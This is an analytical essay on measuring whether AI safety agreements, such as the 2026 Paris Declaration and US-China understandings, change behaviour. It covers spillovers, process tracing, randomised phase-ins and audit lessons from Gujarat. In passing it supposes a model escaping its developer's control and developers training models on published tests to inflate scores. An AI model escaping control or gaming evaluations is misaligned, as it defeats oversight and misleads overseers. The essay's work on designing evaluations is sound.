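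Spillovers can also become an excuse for any agreement that fails. Its defenders can say that it worked if members improve more than outsiders, and that its benefits spread if they don't. Scores alone can't show whether the benefits spread. If members' scores rise by 8 points and outsiders' by 5, outsiders may be copying members, or everyone may have better testing tools. The agreement's effect on joiners is 8 points in the first case and 3 in the second.

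One way to estimate spillover is to compare outsiders that have a lot of contact with members to outsiders that have little. Suppose scores rise by 8 points in the first group and by 2 in the second. If the second group learned nothing from the agreement, and both groups would otherwise have improved equally, then 2 points are the general trend and the other 6 are spillover. Joiners whose scores also rose by 8 points would then have gained 6 from the agreement.

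Researchers have to decide what counts as contact between developers. Bui and Kapon (2012), in *The impact of voluntary programs on polluting behavior*, found that information from American pollution-prevention programmes spread mainly through industry networks, and less between nearby facilities. For AI developers, the relevant ties are probably shared staff, shared evaluators and industry bodies. Google and Meta would count as closely tied to the Paris signatories because they are members of the Frontier Model Forum. The outsiders with the fewest ties may well be Chinese, and they differ from Google and Meta in so many other ways that the comparison would be weak.

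Lyon and Maxwell expect techniques to spread only if the information isn't competitively sensitive. A test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons gives a rival little commercial advantage, so developers can share it. They have more reason to keep quiet about a method that makes a model both safer and more useful. Comparing members with outsiders is therefore most likely to miss an agreement's effect on shared tests, which the Paris signatories promised to develop.

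### Two powers and no comparison group

When the United States and China make an agreement, researchers have no comparable country outside it to study, because no third country has an AI industry of similar size. Each government also watches the other, and such an agreement can hardly work unless they react to each other. The usual methods are therefore of little use for studying the two understandings they reached in 2026.

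The first is the AI incident channel. The United States proposed it a few days before the September summit so that each side could notify the other of incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). By 26 September, both governments had announced a "bilateral communication channel" in nearly identical sentences, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). VOA reported that in mid-November the channel was still not operating and the two sides mostly relied on direct contact between senior officials.

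The channel's effect should be measured against those contacts. If a Chinese model escapes its developer's control in 2027 and Beijing uses the channel to warn Washington, the channel has made a difference only if, without it, Beijing would have telephoned later or not at all. The warning would be stronger evidence of an effect if a junior official sent it within hours, about an incident that China could have hidden. Researchers could compare the delay with earlier cases, for example by checking whether American officials told China anything about the July break-in at Hugging Face before the company disclosed it.

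Silence on the channel would be hard to interpret, since there may have been no serious incidents or neither side may have wanted to report them. Researchers could learn more from routine use. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. If officials who had no way to exchange minor technical reports start doing so every month, the channel has at least changed what they tell each other.

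An incident that passes without a crisis is not enough to show that the channel worked, because relations were improving anyway. At the same summit, the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials then met on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. The two countries were preparing for the next AI dialogue, planned for 27 November, through their trade consultations, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site. Better trade relations could therefore help both the AI talks and the rest of the relationship.

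The two governments may be slow to finish any arrangement of this kind, so the delay in starting the channel isn't strong evidence of bad faith about AI either. The Korea Times reports that a memorandum on preventing military accidents, which Beijing revealed after the same state visit, has also moved slowly amid disagreements within the American administration.

The second understanding, from November, is that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. It appears in no written statement from the talks, VOA reported, and outsiders know of it mainly because Treasury Secretary Bessent described it on television. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. The two governments would still have to decide which operations count as major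 and how much a human must do.

Both governments could probably keep this promise without changing what they do, since neither seems likely to let software start a war on its own. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Ten years without an autonomous attack would therefore give almost no evidence that the 2026 understanding had worked.

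A military slowing its own decisions would be better evidence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its adversaries can. Suppose its exercises in early 2026 let software choose targets and send them directly to missile units, and an order from 2027 requires an officer to review each target first. China would have given up some of the speed it wanted, which is hard to explain if the understanding meant nothing to it. The order would be much weaker evidence if it let the officer approve a hundred targets with one click.

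### Tracing a decision

Asking what an order like this implies is an example of *process tracing*, a method for explaining a single decision. Researchers list the possible explanations and work out which documents, dates and costs they would expect to find if each were true. They then look for this evidence and judge how much better it fits one explanation than the others.

Suppose that in 2027 a company that signed the Paris Declaration delays a model by six weeks so that outsiders can test it for biological risks. Either the declaration constrained the company, or the company would have delayed the model anyway for other reasons, such as existing plans, EU law or the break-ins of summer 2026.

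- **Timing.** If the declaration constrained the company, preparations for the tests should begin after it signed, or after it began to expect an agreement. If it was already careful, its preparations may be older than the negotiations. Von Stein's findings on the IMF show how anticipation can blur this.
- **Internal documents.** A constrained company should have private discussions about what the declaration requires. A company that would have acted anyway has less reason to mention it, except perhaps in a press release.
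- **Costs.** A careful company may willingly pay a high price for safety, so a large cost alone doesn't show that an agreement constrained it. It is more revealing if someone at the company tried to avoid the cost, for instance by asking for an exemption, and lost the argument because of the declaration.

How much a clue should change a researcher's mind depends on how much more likely the clue is under one explanation than under the other. The probabilities below are invented.

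| Clue | Chance of finding it if the declaration constrained the company | Chance if the company would have delayed anyway | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on these tests rose only after the company signed | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| A private memo cites the declaration to overrule managers who opposed the delay | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| A schedule from before the negotiations already includes the delay | 5% | 50% | 0.1 |
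| The company later says in public that the declaration changed its plans | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |

The update uses Bayes' rule in terms of odds, which are the probability that an explanation is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × ratio

Suppose the researchers start with a 20 per cent probability that the declaration constrained the company, because voluntary pledges in other industries have achieved little. The odds are 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. They find that spending on tests rose only after the company signed, which doubles the odds to 0.5, a probability of 33 per cent. They then find the memo, which multiplies the odds by six to 3, a probability of 75 per cent.

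If the researchers had searched for the memo and not found it, the probability would have fallen only from 33 to 27 per cent, because most constrained companies wouldn't have written one either. Political scientists call this kind of clue a *smoking gun*, because finding it is strong evidence but not finding it is only weak evidence against. Finding the old schedule at the start, by contrast, would have lowered the probability from 20 to about 2 per cent, while not finding it would have raised the probability only to about 32.

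Public statements are the easiest evidence to collect but among the weakest. In the example, the company's claim that the declaration changed its plans would raise the probability only from 20 to 23 per cent, since a company that wants a good reputation would probably say this whether or not it was true. Anthropic's statement that its scaling policy led it to build better filters is evidence of this kind. Treasury Secretary Bessent presented the understanding on military AI as one of the major achievements of the president's trip to Asia, but he would probably have said much the same if the understanding had changed nothing.

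Researchers also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the executive who wrote the memo also ordered the new spending. After reading the memo, researchers should expect spending to have risen under either explanation, so the rise is not further evidence for either. The odds are then 0.25 times 6, or 1.5, and the probability is 60 per cent instead of 75.

### Whose probabilities?

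One objection is that researchers make these numbers up. A sceptic might start at 10 per cent and consider the memo only three times as likely under constraint, because managers often cite outside rules to justify what they already wanted. With the same two clues, the sceptic would reach 40 per cent. Someone more trusting who started at 40 per cent and considered the memo ten times as likely under constraint would reach 93 per cent.

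A defender of the method can reply that both analysts moved in the same direction, and that the numbers show where they disagree. The analysts can then argue about how often managers write such memos for convenience, and perhaps look at other companies to find out. Statistical studies also depend on judgement, as the widely differing estimates of the IMF rule's effect show.

This reply is right up to a point, but a range from 40 to 93 per cent is still very wide. Process tracing will rarely settle a case unless researchers find evidence that almost everyone would consider unlikely under one explanation. They can at least prevent some of the worst errors by writing down their probabilities before they see the documents, because it is much easier to believe that a memo proves something after reading it.

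Selective disclosure seems a more serious problem than subjectivity. A company that wants credit for keeping its promises can release the memo and withhold the old schedule. If researchers see only what the company gives them, they should expect a helpful memo under either explanation, so the memo's likelihood ratio falls towards 1. The problem is worse with governments, whose military orders may stay secret for decades. Most such studies would gain more from access to complete files than from better probability estimates.

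Having few actors is an advantage because researchers can study each one closely. Nobody could read the internal files of 3,606 chemical plants, but a small team could study a major decision at each of the nine companies that signed in Paris. Researchers could then estimate the average effect on these companies without comparing them to companies that didn't sign. If there is a 75 per cent chance that the declaration caused the whole of a company's six-week delay, and otherwise it had no effect, the expected effect on that company is 4.5 weeks. Averaging these figures across all nine companies gives the expected effect on joiners. Such a study would miss spillovers unless it also covered the companies that didn't sign. It could also easily miss risky projects that the declaration deterred people from proposing, since these may have left no documents.

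## How could an AI agreement be set up so that its effect can be estimated?

Researchers usually study agreements that nobody designed with evaluation in mind. Governments won't use a lottery to decide who joins. But once members have joined, a lottery could determine when each duty begins, which models inspectors examine or who gets technical help first.

### What a lottery could decide

Suppose twenty developers have joined an agreement that requires outside testing before release, but evaluators can handle only ten of them in the first year. If the organisers draw the first ten by lot, the two groups should be alike on average, including in how careful they already were. Until the second group starts,

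effect of the duty = average score of early starters − average score of those still waiting

If early starters average 66 on the safety scale and the others average 62, the estimated effect is 4 points. Selection can't explain the difference, because all twenty chose to join, but chance easily could with groups this small. This design is called a *randomised phase-in*.

A phase-in compares members that have started with members that are still waiting, so it misses anything that developers changed in order to join. Waiting developers may also prepare early, which shrinks the difference between the two groups. Once every member has started, no comparison group remains for measuring long-term effects.

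The organisers could also give every developer a duty from the start. Half could begin with outside testing and half with incident reporting, and each half would add the other duty a year later. Until then, each half would serve as the comparison group for the other. This works only if reporting incidents doesn't change how companies test their models.

Inspecting a random fifth of all models would give a fair picture of the rest, whereas developers who volunteer models for testing may offer their best ones. But comparing inspected models with uninspected ones would miss much of the effect of inspection, because a developer that might be inspected has reason to be careful with every model. To measure that effect, inspectors would have to vary the chance of inspection, for example by telling developers that it is 10 per cent for models in one randomly chosen group and 50 per cent for models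 in another.

Inspectors would still need to follow up suspicions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons carries out routine inspections, and challenge inspections when one member suspects another. An AI inspectorate could use both kinds and randomise the routine ones.

Technical help is probably the easiest part to randomise. The Paris signatories want evaluation methods to be accessible to countries in different regions. If experts can train five national testing institutes a year and fifteen want training, a lottery is as fair as any other way to decide which go first. Researchers could then compare how many models the trained and untrained institutes test.

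### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change these incentives. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put a random half under new rules:

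1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors signing up.

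About six months after the last audit visits, the team measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not they had filed reports. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or ordered the plant's power cut off.

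The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When the team capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They also introduced the new rules together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The experiment lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors to start colluding with the people who checked them.

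Auditors reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, and the share of readings they recorded as within the limit was 15 percentage points lower. A researcher who had only these audit reports would have wrongly concluded that the reform had made the plants dirtier. An AI agreement that improves audits could make AI development look less safe in the same way, so researchers need a measure of safety that doesn't come from the auditors.

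Much of the Gujarat design could carry over to AI. Under the White House accord, auditors are to report to a committee of each company's own board, and under the Paris text, developers can keep their existing arrangements with evaluators. Members of a future agreement could instead pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators at random, and a second team could repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating a test is in one respect easier for AI than for pollution, because a developer can preserve the exact version of a model, while a factory's emissions change between visits.

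Other differences are less favourable. An AI evaluator may need months to understand a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting started takes a lot of work. There are also far fewer AI developers than factories. The difference in penalties probably matters most. Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, but under an AI agreement without sanctions, auditors might honestly report a dangerous model without anyone having to fix it.

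### Asking voters about a broken promise

Some researchers randomise how a promise is described to the public, which can test whether legal commitments create more pressure at home than informal ones do.

Bansak (2018), in *Comparative Causal Mediation and Relaxing the Assumption of No Mediator-Outcome Confounding*, surveyed 1,602 people in the United States online in August 2015. All of them read that American commandos had used an incapacitating gas against Islamic State militants hiding in a civilian area. One randomly assigned group read nothing more. A second read that using the gas broke an earlier foreign policy commitment, and a third read that it broke an international legal commitment. Bansak chose this gas because few people know whether it is legal, so respondents could believe either version.

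| | Effect of mentioning an informal commitment | Effect of mentioning a legal commitment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproved of the decision | +19.5 points | +32.0 points | 12.5 points |
| Less likely to vote for a senator who supported it | +18.2 points | +28.1 points | 9.9 points |

Respondents who read about a legal commitment were also more likely to call the decision immoral, which may be why more of them disapproved. It is hard to test this, because Bansak randomised the wording and not people's moral judgements. Someone who already distrusts the military might both call the decision immoral and disapprove of it. Bansak's solution was to compare the two wordings. In the simplest case,

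disapproval through immorality = effect of the wording on perceived immorality × effect of perceived immorality on disapproval

Distrust of the military distorts the second factor, but that factor is the same for both wordings, so it cancels out when one result is divided by the other. The path through immorality was about 56 per cent stronger for the legal wording than for the other.

This is good evidence that calling a promise legal can make people angrier when a government breaks it. It doesn't measure the effect of an agreement, because no government in the experiment joined anything or changed its conduct. The researchers also told respondents about the violation, but voters may never hear that a developer skipped a test. And if leaders expect voters to punish violations, some will refuse to sign, as Böhmelt and Butkutė suggest democracies do with strict environmental treaties. Public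 anger could therefore both constrain members and discourage governments that might not comply from joining. A similar survey about AI could help negotiators choose between a treaty and a declaration, but they would still need data on conduct to learn whether either works.

### How treaties evaluate themselves

Many environmental treaties require members to review whether the treaty is effective. Selin and Selin (2026), in *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement*, compared how members do this under seven treaties on the ozone layer, persistent organic pollutants, mercury and climate change. They divide the process into four steps, in which members agree on objectives, choose indicators to represent them, ask whether the treaty caused any change in the indicators (attribution), and revise the treaty in response. Selin and Selin conclude that these reviews are political processes,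 which members use to learn and hold one another to account.

The Stockholm Convention restricts persistent organic pollutants, which are long-lived chemicals that can travel far from their source. Its members have adapted or merged some indicators over successive reviews, and a lack of monitoring data makes these reviews difficult, according to Hristina Talkova's report on a lecture Selin and Selin gave in Vienna in November 2025. Selin and Selin write in *Do International Environmental Treaties Work* that members of the newer Minamata Convention on mercury are drawing on this experience in their own first review.

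Indicators are much better at showing progress than at showing its cause. For example, the global stocktake under the Paris climate agreement is used to assess countries' collective progress toward the agreement's goals, and its designers did not intend it to single out individual countries. It does not compare that progress with what would have happened without the agreement.

The Stockholm Convention's history allows a better comparison, because it began with twelve pollutants and members have since added 24 more. Researchers could compare chemicals that members restricted early with similar ones they restricted later. But if members tend to list chemicals that industry has already given up, selection bias would return through the choice of chemicals. An AI agreement could avoid this by fixing its list of dangerous capabilities at the start and drawing lots to decide the order in which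 members must start testing for each one.

### A plan for the Paris Declaration

The plan below is a proposal, not something the signatories have agreed to. It begins with outcomes that correspond to what they promised.

| Promise | What to record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce dangerous misuse | How often released models help with harmful biological and cyber requests | The researchers' own tests |
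| Disclose capabilities and risks | Days between a model's release and its model card | Archived web pages |
| Support independent evaluation | Share of major models that outsiders tested before release, and for how long | Evaluators' records |
| Maintain shutdown mechanisms, including during training | Whether a drill stops a running system, and how quickly | Witnessed drills |
| Share information on serious incidents | Hours from discovery to report | Logs kept by whoever receives the reports |

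The first row should be the main outcome, because researchers can measure it the same way for companies that didn't sign. Drills and incident logs will probably be available only for signatories, so researchers can use them to check whether companies kept their promises, but not whether the declaration was the reason.

Published lists of signatories differ, so the evaluators should first ask the French government for a definitive list. They should also record when each company joined, because more companies can still sign.

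The duties have no set start date, so the baseline has to come from models released before 9 November 2026. Researchers should test models released before the July break-ins separately from those released between the break-ins and 9 November. If the signatories' scores had already risen sharply by October, the declaration probably didn't cause the rise.

Five signatories build general-purpose language models that researchers could compare with those of non-signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. The most similar non-signatories are Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon. Alibaba and DeepSeek could be added, but researchers should also report results without them, because Chinese developers work under different rules. All six non-signatories should say whether they have adopted any of the Paris tests, because if they copied them, the comparison would miss part of the declaration's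 effect.

**Other events.** Someone should keep a dated log of new laws, serious incidents and other agreements, writing each entry before seeing the results. The log would already include the White House accord and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027. Another agreement could follow within months, since Britain plans to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews.

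The researchers should publish their main outcome, comparison group and calculations before they collect any results from 2027. Otherwise they could try five outcomes, three comparison groups and two baselines, which makes 30 analyses. If the declaration had no effect and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5 per cent level would be 79 per cent (1 − 0.95³⁰). Analyses of the same companies aren't independent, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5 per cent.

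The plan should also state the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. For groups this small, an effect has about an 80 per cent chance of producing a significant result if it is at least

3.1 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here s is the standard deviation of companies' changes in score, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of signatories and outsiders. If s is 10 points, the smallest detectable effect with five signatories and six outsiders is about 19 points, more than twice the 8-point effect in the earlier invented examples. Detecting an effect of 5 points would take about 63 companies in each group, far more than build frontier models.

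We would therefore learn little from a result that isn't statistically significant. If the estimated effect were 5 points, the range of uncertainty would run from about −9 to 19. The researchers should commit in advance to calling such a result inconclusive, so that neither critics nor supporters can claim it settles the question.

The study would be more informative if it also traced individual decisions at each signatory and randomised part of the testing. Suppose signatories release 60 models over two years, and national institutes have time to examine 30 of them before release. If the institutes choose those 30 at random, and researchers later run the same separate test on all 60, the researchers could detect an effect of about 7 points. That figure assumes that models' scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is optimistic because models from the same company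 share staff and methods. The result would measure the effect of outside testing, not of the whole declaration, but outside testing is one of the declaration's main promises, and governments could use the result to decide whether to pay for more of it.

### What evaluation costs

Phasing in an agreement by lottery can leave people unprotected while some developers wait for outside testing. If testing prevents one serious incident a year for every ten developers, making ten developers wait a year allows one incident that testing would have prevented. If evaluators could only have reached half the developers anyway, the lottery changes which developers wait but not how many. Even then, officials might have prevented more harm by starting with the most dangerous models.

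They could test those models first and draw lots for the rest. This seems right when the danger is severe, but it makes the study less useful. In Gujarat, almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, so an experiment that left them out would have found very little.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues. AI companies have similar worries, and making the results anonymous offers little protection when there are only five of them. A national testing institute could analyse the confidential data and publish only the estimates. Outsiders couldn't check its work, so an institute in another country should repeat the analysis.

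Companies may also learn to do well on whatever researchers measure. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and, as Duflo and colleagues note, could have switched on their pollution controls just for the day. Similarly, an AI developer could train its models on a published test. Researchers can detect this by keeping some questions secret. If signatories improve by 10 points on the published questions and by 1 point on the secret ones, most of the apparent progress is probably test preparation.

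Governments may not want to know whether their agreement works, especially if they have told voters it is a success. They can also stop cooperating for unrelated reasons. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022, and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but confirming this became much harder. An evaluation of an AI agreement should therefore rely as far as possible on evidence that doesn't need members' consent, such as tests of released models.

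### Acting before the effect is known

People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe may object that governments can't wait for studies like these. The harm might be irreversible, and a comparison of eleven companies could miss a worthwhile effect. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a 20 per cent chance that an agreement reduces this risk by a tenth. Signing would lower the expected risk by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000, a year. That would easily justify spending a few million dollars on tests. Talkova makes a similar point about the Paris climate agreement. Carbon dioxide emissions have not fallen as much as governments intended, but they might have risen more without the agreement.

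This is a strong argument for signing, but it doesn't justify ignoring the results. A weak agreement can do harm if governments believe it is working and put off a stronger one. It also takes time that negotiators and safety staff could have spent on something else.

Evaluation also need not delay an agreement. In Gujarat, the audit scheme continued during the experiment, and plants that the lottery left out of the new rules stayed under the old ones. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. The Paris signatories could likewise begin every duty they are ready for, and use lotteries only where there are too few evaluators to cover everyone. Measuring the baseline is more urgent, because developers withdraw old models. Testing institutes could start on it before the signatories have settled how the rest of the declaration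 will work.
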